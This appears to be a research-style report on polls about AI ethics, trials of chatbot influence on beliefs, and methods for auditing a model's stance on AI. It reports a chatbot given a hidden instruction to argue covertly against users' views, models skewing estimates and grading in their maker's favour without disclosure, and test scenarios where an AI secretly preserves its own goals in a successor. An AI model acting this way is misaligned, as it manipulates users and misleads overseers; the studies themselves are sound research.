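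European Union law now treats AI-generated deception and sexual images differently. It addresses deception mainly through labels, which have been compulsory for deepfakes since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An amendment to the EU's AI Act bans "nudification" apps, which generate sexual pictures of real people, and AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). The bans have applied since 2 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

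Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the amendment through the European Parliament, gave a moral reason for the ban. In the Parliament's announcement of the vote, *AI Act*, he did not mention deception but said that such apps affect real people, mostly women, and serve to humiliate, degrade and objectify them.

The ban covers general image generators, the kind of tool YouGov asked about, as well as apps designed for the purpose. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), companies may not market a system without reasonable measures to prevent it from creating non-consensual sexual and intimate content. The American poll's results largely match the European law here, but they can't show that the ban reflects Europeans' views. The match is weaker for public figures, because a majority of YouGov's respondents would stop AI tools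 from making realistic images of them, while the EU requires a label.

Developers rarely get an answer as clear as the one on non-consensual sexual images. A developer that sells an image generator in the EU must prevent them whatever its users think, and nearly all groups of respondents in the American poll would want it to. It would arrive at the same rule whether it counted the views of young people or old people, Democrats or Republicans.

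### Automation of work

Most polls on AI and work measure what people expect to happen, and most people expect job losses. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 70% thought that advances in AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025, and only 7% expected an increase. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. The share was 63% in a February poll for The Economist, and YouGov's *Most Americans say AI will reduce number of jobs in US* (2026) reports no significant change since September 2025.

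These answers don't show whether people think employers are doing wrong. An economist who welcomes automation and a union organiser who wants to stop it could both tick "fewer jobs". The answers also mostly don't reflect people's fear for their own jobs, since only 30% of workers in the Quinnipiac poll were very or somewhat concerned that AI would make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. Generation Z was the most pessimistic age group, with 81% expecting fewer opportunities.

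CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* reports that in a March 2026 survey of 2,500 adults, those who expected AI to reduce jobs were more likely than others to want to restrict it. They may want limits because they expect harm, or they may expect harm because they already distrust AI. A single survey can't separate these explanations.

In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) asked whether AI will take away people's sense of purpose, a harm that would remain even if everyone who lost a job kept an income. In their May 2026 survey of 1,505 American adults, 64% agreed that AI will replace people in most tasks and so "undermine our sense of purpose and meaning in life", while 36% agreed that it will free people from most routine tasks and let them find greater purpose.

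The 64% probably overstates how settled this view is. The two statements describe different outcomes, but in one AI takes over most tasks and in the other only most routine ones. Someone could consistently accept both, because losing routine tasks may make life more meaningful even if losing most tasks would make it less so. The percentages also add up to 100, so nobody was recorded as expecting little change. When the same survey asked separately whether people would maintain their motivation and sense of purpose as AI advances, 46% were not confident, 15% were confident, and 39% were in between, a position that people could not express when choosing between the two statements.

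Even a person who is certain that AI will undermine purpose hasn't said that anyone is to blame, or that a government should prevent it. The polls contain a few questions that come closer to a judgement:

- Quinnipiac found that 80% would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor, and 15% would be willing. This is a strong preference about one's own working life. It doesn't show what people think employers may do to others.
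- Pew asked people to imagine that a helpful customer service representative turned out to be an AI chatbot. It would make 41% feel worse about the experience, but 53% would feel no different. As customers, at least, many people don't mind automation that works.
- In YouGov's questions about films, 71% found it unacceptable to replace all the actors, but only 22% found it unacceptable to have AI translate subtitles. Both take paid work away from people. If job loss were the main objection, translators should get more sympathy than they do.

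The film results suggest that people's views on automation depend on the job being automated. They may feel that audiences pay partly to see a human act but read subtitles mostly to find out what the characters are saying, though translators might disagree. A developer therefore can't infer a general attitude to automation from a poll about one industry.

Pew's 2017 question about limits on automation was much closer to a moral judgement than most current questions are. None of the 2026 polls described here repeats it. The nearest current question is probably YouGov's on replacing actors, but the difference between the 58% who favoured limits and the 71% who opposed replacing actors is weak evidence that opinion has changed. Pew asked about jobs in general and specified that the machines were better and cheaper, whereas people may oppose replacing actors partly because they expect the films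 to be worse.

Pew has repeatedly asked Americans a broader question about how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022, 52% in August 2023 and 52% in June 2026. The 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and included a short explanation, but the change in wording seems to have had little effect, since the 2021 and 2022 results are almost the same.

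In Pew's surveys, the entire rise in concern came in the first months after ChatGPT's release, when news coverage of AI was growing quickly and becoming more alarming. Concern then stayed level for three years, while far more people began to use chatbots. Quinnipiac's results are less stable. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. In September it was 53%, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Pew's question has a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which may hide some of this movement. Neither series measures whether people think automation is wrong, but in both, opinion of AI worsened as people became more familiar with it.

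### Which issues people agree on most

The five issues can be ranked by how much people agree in their moral judgements, leaving aside their predictions. The table includes results on companionship and machine welfare from the surveys by CIP, the Sentience Institute, and Dreksler and colleagues. Figures are for American adults unless noted.

| Rank | Issue | Where agreement is widest | Where people divide |
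|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deepfakes | 88% would not allow explicit content of real adults without consent; 4% would | Images of public figures: 59% against, 21% in favour |
| 2 | AI companionship | 73% worldwide support discouraging children's attachment to AI | 54% worldwide accept companions for lonely people |
| 3 | AI art and authorship | 76% find it very or extremely important to be able to tell AI work from human work | 49% would like an AI painting less; 48% would not change their view |
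| 4 | Automation of work | 80% would not want an AI supervisor | Limits on replacing workers: 58% for, 41% against in 2017 |
| 5 | Machine welfare | 71% of those with an opinion said in 2023 that sentient AI deserves respect | Support for a ban on sentient AI: 66% in one 2024 survey, 31% in another |

Deepfakes clearly rank first. Machine welfare ranks last because the wide agreement on respect applies only to an AI that can feel. The order of the other three is less certain because it is based on different questions put to different samples, and one good poll on whether training needs consent could move art up or down. Automation would rank second if predictions counted, since about seven in ten Americans expect job losses and hardly anyone expects gains. It ranks fourth because the 80% who would refuse an AI supervisor expressed a preference about their own jobs, and people split fairly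 evenly on the only direct question about limits on replacing workers.

A model can be most definite about deepfakes. If a user asks it to turn a photograph of a colleague into a nude image, it can refuse and say that making it would wrong her. If the user wants a caricature of a president, public opinion gives less guidance, and the model could reasonably help as long as the result doesn't pass for a real photograph.

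A model can be cautious with a child who is becoming attached to a chatbot without lecturing a lonely adult who enjoys talking to one. When a user asks whether AI art is wrong, the model should first find out which of the four questions the user means. It can advise a user to tell buyers that AI made a picture, since most people want to know. If the user asks whether the picture is worth less, the model should say that Americans are evenly divided and that young people are the most critical.

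Automation is the topic on which a model could most easily mislead people while citing accurate figures. Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. They may also think it is wrong to replace workers with AI, but current polls don't establish that. A manager who asks whether it would be wrong to replace a team of translators needs the arguments on each side, including what would happen to the translators, more than a poll result.

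The public has no majority view about the interests of present AI systems. The only majority view on machine welfare that a model can report is conditional, and applies to an AI that could feel.

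## Measuring how far AI has shaped people's views

If a survey records people's exposure to AI, a developer can compare the views of people who use chatbots with the views of people who don't. The two groups usually differ, but the difference doesn't measure how much AI changed users' minds. People who already like AI are more likely to use it, so the groups would probably differ even if chatbots never persuaded anyone. To measure influence, researchers need to randomly assign people to different kinds of exposure, which they have only begun to do for beliefs about AI.

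### Users and non-users

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 American adults conducted in June and July of that year. It splits their answers by how much they had used AI in the past month: not at all (non-users), a few times at most (light users), and many times or almost every day (heavy users).

| Expected impact of AI over the next 10 years | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
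|---|---|---|---|
| Positive for the United States | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Negative for the United States | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Negative for employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Negative for privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users were three times as likely as non-users to expect AI to be good for the country. Using AI may have made them more optimistic, but optimists may also have been more likely to start using it. People whose work benefits from AI have a reason both to use it and to welcome it. The three usage groups hardly differed on jobs and privacy, so even the raw gap depends on the question asked.

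Pollsters can adjust such comparisons for age, education or party. Adjusting for age helps because adults under 30 are more likely than people over 65 to use AI but less likely to expect it to benefit the country (11% against 21%). But the most important adjustment would be for how much these respondents liked AI before they first tried it, which nobody recorded.

Comparing the groups over time can also be misleading, because people can move between them. When the centre asked the same question in February and March, 23% of heavy users expected a positive impact, compared with 29% in the later survey. Over the same period, the figure for the whole sample rose only from 17% to 18%, while heavy users shrank from 38% of the sample to 34% and non-users grew from 16% to 21%. If some disappointed users cut back, the remaining heavy users would be more positive on average without anyone having changed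 their mind. The rise among heavy users is also small enough that sampling error could explain it.

Researchers can avoid the problem of shifting groups by using a panel, in which they survey the same people repeatedly. Panels also show what people were like before they used AI in a particular way. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, asked 114 adults about their motives for using AI and surveyed them again a year later. Those who started with stronger motives, such as escaping stress or relieving loneliness, later reported more problematic use, meaning use that was hard to control and interfered with their lives. With only the later survey, researchers might have attributed the whole pattern to AI, when part of it may have come from what people wanted from AI beforehand.

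### Four weeks with a warmer or a colder model

A British trial provides the best evidence that chatbots can change what people believe about AI. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census by age, gender and race. They talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some participants got a relationship-seeking model, which joked, expressed feelings and showed an interest in the user. Others got a relationship-avoiding model, which was formal and impersonal.

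All of them used Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download and modify. The researchers made it warmer or colder by changing its activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text:

1. They generated thousands of pairs of replies, with one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding reply to the same message.
2. From these pairs they trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes warm replies more likely when added to the activations and cold replies more likely when subtracted.
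3. During the conversations they set the strength of the effect with a multiplier, λ:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier had five settings, from −1 (the coldest) to +1 (the warmest). At 0 the model behaved as usual. The researchers chose this method over a written instruction because users can persuade a model to abandon an instruction. In simulated conversations where the user asked the model to change its style midway, the scores of models with written instructions fell by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking behaviour, while those of strongly steered models moved by less than a quarter of a point.

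After four weeks, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether AI assistants are actually conscious, feel emotions, are aware of their own existence, get upset when insulted and feel pleased when thanked. The average across these five questions was 4.93 points higher among people who had used relationship-seeking models than among those who had used relationship-avoiding ones. Most participants still thought AI was not truly conscious. The two groups differed more on how conscious AI *seems*, by 11.01 points, and on a scale from seeing the model as a tool to seeing it as a friend, by 14.48 points.

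Kirk and colleagues also gave 1,506 other people a single session with one of the models. About a month later, belief that AI is conscious was only 0.88 points higher in the relationship-seeking group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers conclude that changing beliefs about AI in general takes repeated conversations. This is plausible but not certain, because people in the longer trial answered right after their last conversation, while people in the single-session study answered a month later, when any effect may have faded. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

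The 4.93-point difference is between warm and cold AI models, not between AI and no AI. The trial measured these beliefs only at the end, so the warm models may have raised belief in AI consciousness, the cold ones may have lowered it, or both. A third of the participants had also already used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year.

The chatbots used by the warm and cold groups also differed more than most products on the market do. Their average λ settings were 1.5 apart. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model was about as warm as Llama with λ set to 0.28. If belief rises linearly with λ, as it roughly did in the trial, moving from 0 to 0.28 would raise it by 4.93 × 0.28 / 1.5, or about 0.9 points. A company that made its chatbot a little friendlier would therefore probably change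 its users' beliefs only slightly in a month.

Belief in AI consciousness is not itself a moral view. Someone who comes to think that AI may feel pain has a new reason to oppose deleting an AI companion, but may still find deletion acceptable or never consider the question. The researchers would have had to ask about deletion too to know whether people opposed it.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

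A chatbot might also influence people by arguing for a position. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a company could shift opinion by having its chatbot slip arguments into everyday conversations. They built a full-featured chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who first used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. Then they assigned 3,160 of them by chance to three groups for eight weeks:

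- The covert group used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening.
- The control group used the ordinary chatbot.
- The open-argument group also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

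Basic income is closely related to the moral questions about automation, because people often propose it as a response to jobs lost to AI. The researchers also expected views on it to be easy to change, since it gets little public attention and has supporters in both parties.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved views by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers are spread) towards the side the chatbot argued for, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes-or-no vote. Covert argument shifted this vote by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

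The covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to argue, raising basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, two thirds of that group had not encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. They did this for all three groups so that only the covert argument would differ. Even then, 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject.

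This accounts for only part of the small effect. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the researchers could estimate the effect on those people:

effect on people reached = effect on the whole group / increase in the share reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

That is still about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. One likely reason is that the covert arguments were short. The sentences mentioning basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, against 212 in the open one. The amount of information matters in other experiments too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI changed people's policy views more than elite debaters did, but its advantage over coached debaters disappeared when it had to write messages of human length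 at human speed.

Timing may also have mattered. People in the open-argument group gave their final answers right after the conversation, whereas a covert argument might have come weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099. These people were not randomly selected from the group, so this only weakly suggests that the effect fades.

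Users in the covert persuasion group were also somewhat more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

### Why the two trials don't contradict each other

A friendly manner can change what people believe about AI, even though eight weeks of argument barely change their views on an economic policy. The two effects are also measured on different scales. Assuming that answers about AI consciousness had a standard deviation of 25 points, 4.93 points would be about 0.2 standard deviations, which is closer to the effect of the open conversation than to that of covert argument.

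Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial encountered the model's warmth or coldness in every reply, whereas most conversations in the covert group never touched on basic income. The model's manner was also relevant to whether AI has feelings, but not to whether the government should pay everyone a basic income of $1,500 a month. A chatbot that says it enjoyed yesterday's conversation seems to provide evidence of feelings, even if its developer merely trained it to talk that way.

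A 28-day trial run with OpenAI supports the idea that the content of conversations with AI matters more than use alone. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, randomly assigning them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. The share who would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2% in the personal-topic group and from 24.9% to 34.4% in the free-choice group, but did not rise in the non-personal group, where it went from 20.2% to 19.0%.

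If this holds more widely, AI should influence people's views most on machine welfare and companionship, because ordinary conversations with a chatbot give people an impression of what it is and what its company is like. It should have less influence on views about automation and deepfakes, which don't come up in most conversations. This is still a prediction, because Velez and colleagues tested only one economic policy, and Kirk and colleagues measured beliefs about AI rather than judgements about how to treat it. To test it, researchers could give a chatbot a hidden instruction to argue for or against protecting AI companions from deletion, and count how often the subject comes up.

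### What people hear about AI from other people

People can also come to see AI as a companion because somebody describes it that way. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 470 American participants a video under five minutes long that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The others saw no video. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

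The average rating was 2.76 among people who saw the companion video and 2.40 among everyone else. The first group rated emotional capacities (2.15 against 1.62) and cognitive ones (5.00 against 4.47) higher, but not bodily ones such as feeling tired. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers had generalized beyond what it said. The machine and tool videos did not change these ratings, although they made people more confident that they could get language models to do what they want. The companion effect appeared again nine months later in a second experiment with 604 people.

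A short video about AI can apparently change beliefs about AI's mind by roughly as much as a month of conversations with a warm model instead of a cold one. Chen and colleagues' difference of 0.36 on a seven-point scale is 6% of the scale's range, and Kirk and colleagues' difference of 4.93 points is 5% of the range of their scale. However, the two studies asked different questions, and Chen and colleagues measured the effect minutes after the video, when it was probably at its strongest.

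A survey that finds a change in people's views about AI may not show what caused it. Suppose more users of companion apps come to believe that AI has feelings. The companions may have persuaded them, or the apps' advertisements may have done so before the first conversation. Changing the model's answers would affect only the companions' influence, so a developer can't assume that it would reverse the rise.

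### News and party politics

Party politics can strongly affect people's confidence in AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% for Democrats and 56% for Republicans. Confidence among all Americans barely changed, at 46%.

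Over the same period, the share of Americans who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%. Because confidence moved more than ten points in opposite directions among supporters of the two parties, the overall figures are not enough to conclude that confidence was stable or that wider use had no effect on it.

Chatbots don't easily explain the swap, because they would have had to make Democrats less confident and Republicans more confident. Politics is a more likely cause. A Republican administration took office in January 2025, and people may trust a technology more when their own party oversees it. The survey doesn't test this explanation. It also used an opt-in panel, though selection bias would have to be large and change direction to produce the swap.

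The Annenberg panel is a clearer case of opinion changing for some reason other than AI use. Among the 1,241 people who answered both surveys in 2026, opposition to new data centres in their area rose by 12.5 percentage points in about four months. In the full samples, it rose from 53% to 64% among non-users and from 48% to 60% among both light and heavy users. Because opposition rose about as much among people who never used AI as among those who used it every day, news, local disputes and worries about electricity bills are more plausible causes than conversations with chatbots. Over the same months, the share of the panel expecting AI to be bad for the country hardly changed.

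The effects of news and chatbots on public opinion are hardest to separate in 2023, when Pew found a jump in concern about AI, because chatbot use and alarming coverage grew at the same time. The AIMS surveys found hardly any change around then in views on how to treat sentient AI, so any influence from either source varied by question.

Random assignment removes this difficulty within a trial. If an alarming story about AI had broken during Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, it would have reached users of both the warm and the cold models, so the difference between the groups would still have reflected the models. Asking people what shaped their opinions is less reliable because they may not know, but a survey that records exposure can at least include questions about recent news and party affiliation.

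### How far could the average have moved?

A developer can combine the results of a trial with data on use to estimate how far one kind of exposure could have moved public opinion:

change in the average = share of people exposed × average change among them

If a third of people were exposed and exposure moved them by 5 points on a 100-point scale, the average moved by 5/3, or about 1.7 points. These numbers are close to the ones in Kirk and colleagues' trial, where 33% of participants had already used AI for companionship or support and the warm models made a difference of 4.93 points. The result changes with the assumptions:

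| Share exposed | Change among the exposed | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 5 points | 0.6 points |
| 33% | 5 points | 1.7 points |
| 33% | 15 points | 5 points |
| 100% | 5 points | 5 points |

The first row is roughly the share of participants who had used AI for these purposes at least weekly. Use that frequent is closer to what the trial tested than occasional use is. The third row covers the case where several years of use have three times the effect of four weeks. No trial has lasted long enough to test this.

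The developer can use this calculation to check explanations. If average belief in AI consciousness had risen by 10 points, exposure of the kind in the second row could account for less than a fifth of the rise, and the developer would need to look for other causes. But 1.7 points is an upper limit only if exposure in daily life is no stronger than in the trial and users don't affect anyone else. The second condition is doubtful because users of companions talk to their friends and appear in news stories. The trial's figure also leaves out the effect of anything warm and cold models share, such as fluent conversation, which may by itself persuade some people that a model has a mind.

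A small change in average opinion can hide a lot of influence on individuals. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the open chatbot argued supporters of basic income towards opposing it and opponents towards supporting it. If a population had similar numbers on each side, much of this influence would cancel out, and a poll might find little change even though the chatbot had altered many people's views. The average therefore can't show how common such influence is. Whether it should disqualify a view is a separate question.

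Polls would struggle to detect a change of 1.7 points in any case. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two surveys, a pollster needs roughly this many people in each:

people per survey = 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

If the standard deviation is 25 points, which is also an assumption, the required sample is about 3,500 people, nearly three times the size of an AIMS wave. Surveying the same people twice reduces that number, because their earlier answers account for much of the variation in their later ones.

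### What a society without AI would think

A trial that compares AI with no AI has to keep some people away from AI. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included such a group in a three-week trial of 1,364 Americans, but their main results compare a flattering model with a neutral one, so they again measure the effect of a model's manner. Compared with the neutral model, the flattering one narrowed the gap between people's willingness to seek advice from AI and from close friends and family by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale.

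Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. The two-week group became less lonely relative to the one-day group and saw more people in person. The researchers did not ask for opinions about AI, but the same design could be used to ask participants before, during and after the break whether AI companions are acceptable or whether deleting one could be wrong.

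Even then, the results would apply only to a temporary break for certain users. Zhao and colleagues recruited people willing to stop for $40 a week, which leaves out those most attached to AI. About 19% of those in the two-week group who finished the study did not fully comply. More importantly, someone who has talked to ChatGPT for two years still remembers those conversations after a browser extension blocks it. If their views stayed the same during the break, AI might have had no effect on them or a lasting one.

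Researchers could instead introduce AI to people who have never used it, but Zhao and colleagues point out that this is getting harder as fewer such people remain. Those who remain are also unusual, because they have avoided a technology that most people around them have tried, sometimes for reasons related to the moral views being studied.

A trial that assigns individuals to use or avoid AI cannot show what people would think in a society without it, because both groups live in the same society, read the same news, and have friends and employers who use AI. An illustrator assigned to stop using chatbots would still face competition from image generators. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign whole societies to have AI or not, and keep them isolated from one another for years.

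The comparison would not make sense for every question. People in a society without AI companions could have views about imaginary ones, as Americans did about sentient machines in 2021, but nobody there would have had to decide whether to delete one. A developer can still use a trial to answer a narrower and more useful question, whether people would answer differently if its own model had behaved or argued differently. The trial needs to ask about the moral view itself and follow people for long enough to see whether any change lasts.

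## Finding out what the model already says about AI

A developer has to know what its model says about AI now before it can test whether the model changes people's views about AI. Any trained model has a stance on AI, meaning a consistent lean in its statements and advice on the subject. This lean affects the answers it gives to everyone who asks, such as a manager deciding whether to replace a team of translators with AI.

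A model's stance on AI can also distort the evidence about public opinion. Researchers use language models to draft survey questions, interview people and sort written answers. Suppose 400 of 1,000 comments on AI companions are hostile, and a model labels one in ten of those "mixed". The results will show 360 hostile comments. Checks for machine-written text won't catch the error, because people wrote every comment.

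### An audit in four steps

1. Ask for opinions directly. Put a question such as "Is it wrong to delete an AI companion?" to the model in several wordings, many times each, and change the order of any answer options. Count refusals and "both sides" answers separately.
2. Ask for advice in which AI is one option. Ask what to study, how to cope with loneliness or how to get a children's book illustrated, without mentioning AI. Record how often the model recommends AI and how high it ranks it.
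3. Change only the label. Send two requests that are identical except that one says "AI" and the other "human", or that they name different companies. If the answers differ consistently, the label caused the difference.
4. Compare the answers with representative surveys. Use the pollster's exact question and answer options.

A company's published rules don't reliably show what its model says about AI. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. Training can lag behind changes to the document, and a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

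### Advice that leans towards AI

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) reports three experiments on the same 11 models. In the first, the models ranked five recommendations in answer to each of 100 open-ended questions about what to invest in, what to study, which career to choose and what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually ranked first when it did. It was in nearly every list about studies or start-ups, but in only 41% of those about investments.

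This could simply be good advice. Nobody knows how often a model ought to recommend AI, so the researchers call the result prominence rather than bias. To test for bias, they needed estimates they could check.

They had the models estimate salaries for 2,004 American jobs in government records. Half had AI-related titles, and the researchers matched these with other jobs in the same occupation, industry and state. The models overestimated the AI salaries by 11.0% on average and the others by 3.5%. For 495 matched pairs, the researchers then swapped the titles and left every other detail alone. The AI title by itself raised the predicted salary by 10.17%. According to the records, the AI jobs in these pairs paid 2.66% more, so the models exaggerated the difference:

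excess = 1.1017 / 1.0266 − 1 ≈ 7.3%

The 10% figure is more reliable than the 7.3% figure. The records give each job's "prevailing wage", which is usually a standard rate for the occupation, area and level of seniority. The researchers had already matched the jobs on occupation, state and level, so if an employer pays extra for AI skills, much of that extra would be missing from the records. The real premium could therefore be larger than 2.66%, and the models' exaggeration smaller.

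The third experiment doesn't have this weakness. The models predicted how many degrees and other credentials particular college programmes had awarded in a year. They overestimated the numbers for AI programmes by about 28% more than those for similar programmes in fields such as computer science and cybersecurity. All 11 models leaned towards AI in both the salary and college experiments.

Salary estimates can affect people's moral views. An illustrator who asks whether to retrain may get an inflated salary estimate for AI work and conclude that resisting automation is pointless. The same model might give a balanced answer if she asked whether automating illustration is wrong, so the first step of the audit alone would miss the problem.

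### Tests that give opposite results

The same model can seem biased against machines in one test and in favour of them in another. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, first asked eight models to rate, from 1 to 100, their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm for each of 27 tasks, such as flying a plane or recommending music. Every model rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points.

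The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with what had actually happened, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human was the better predictor in half of the trials, so a model that always chose the better one would have chosen each equally often. When the task was to predict students' performance, the models chose the algorithm 70% of the time. Even for heart disease, where the preference was weakest, they chose the algorithm 53% of the time and the human 35%.

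These results come from models available in mid-2024, and the contradiction was greater in the smaller ones, so the numbers may not apply to current systems. They still show why an audit needs more than trust ratings. A developer that only asked for ratings would have concluded that its model needed to be made more favourable to machines, although the model already favoured them when it had to choose.

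The contradiction may come from the training text. People often say that they distrust algorithms, and the models' ratings mostly agreed with those that people gave in an earlier study. The models had no such obvious example to copy when they placed bets. They also rated an "expert algorithm" higher than a plain "algorithm", and an "LLM agent" lower, so an auditor should try several names for the machine, including the ones that users of the product would type.

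### How models answer questions about their makers

A developer's own name is another label worth testing. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether models' preferences affect answers that users expect to be impartial. In one test, a user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst. The answer shouldn't depend on which company the user has in mind, but Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI.

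In another test, the user shows the model a tweet that criticises language models and tags an AI company. The user then asks how likely it is that any company will use language models to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The results across the two tests were as follows:

- Claude models favoured Anthropic.
- OpenAI's GPT models showed no bias.
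- Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

Claude's answers to the investment question often included a conflict of interest disclosure, but they rarely disclosed that the estimate was biased. A reader would know there was a reason for bias, but not that it had affected the estimate.

The GPT models' lack of bias did not extend to every task. Betley and colleagues also gave coding agents a file of written responses to grade. One model had written all of them, but the file attributed them to different models. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, gave higher scores to responses labelled as Claude Opus 3's than to those labelled as GPT-4o's. OpenAI's agent, Codex, scored the GPT-4o-labelled responses higher on one of two sets of responses. Telling the agents to be fair removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

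This test is the closest to a developer using its own model to sort public comments. If some of the comments are about the developer's products, the developer should remove its name from them before sorting them and have people check a sample of the results.

The tests don't rank the companies. Betley and colleagues developed most of them by trying them on Claude, which probably makes Claude look worse than it would on tests developed with another model. A model that shows no bias may have no preference about the outcome, in which case the test can't show whether it would hide one. Many of the biases were small.

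### Comparing the model with the public

Few researchers have taken the last step of the audit. Trabelsi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bojic and others, who asked models survey questions and found that the models were more positive about AGI than people are. No similar comparison appears to have been published for AI companions, AI art or deepfakes.

The calculation is simple. In YouGov's survey on films, 33% of people found it acceptable for AI to write the script, 50% found it unacceptable and the other 17% did neither. Suppose that a model, asked the same question many times, chooses these answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The distance between the two sets of answers is half the sum of the differences:

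distance = (27 + 20 + 7) / 2 = 27 percentage points

Matching the public's answers would mean changing 27% of the model's. The developer should compare this figure with the difference between two surveys of people, since even those never match exactly.

Asking one model a question a thousand times is different from polling a thousand people, because a model that answers "acceptable" every time may just be consistently giving its most likely answer. It helps to also ask the model what share of Americans find AI scripts acceptable. A model that takes no side will still mislead its users if it wrongly reports that most people approve. Not every gap between the model's answers and public opinion is a fault. For instance, the developer has no reason to move the model's answer on whether AI is conscious towards the public average.

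### Where the stance comes from

A model's stance on AI can come from its training text, from the people who rated its answers or from the company's rules. The best evidence on the effect of training text is in *Alignment Pretraining* by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), who trained four versions of a language model from scratch and varied only the text about AI. Each version had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), which is small by current standards.

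To test the versions, the researchers told each one that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in 4,174 scenarios. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve the assistant's own goals. The researchers also had other models write millions of news articles, research papers, stories and other documents about AI systems that faced many of these situations and behaved well or badly. These documents made up about 1% of the training text for the two versions that received them.

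| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, situations in the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary amount plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary amount plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The fall to 9% is much stronger evidence than the rise to 51%. The benefit of the good examples carried over to situations that the documents didn't cover, and it lasted through later training in helpfulness and safety. After that training, when the researchers instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The harm from the bad examples didn't carry over to other situations, and after the later training, the model trained on them made fewer misaligned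 choices than the one trained on ordinary text.

The researchers trained each version only once, and choosing between two written actions is very different from acting in the world. They also measured a model's answers about how an AI would behave, not its opinions on AI companions or AI art. Still, the results make it plausible that a model learns a stance on AI from what people and machines have written about AI.

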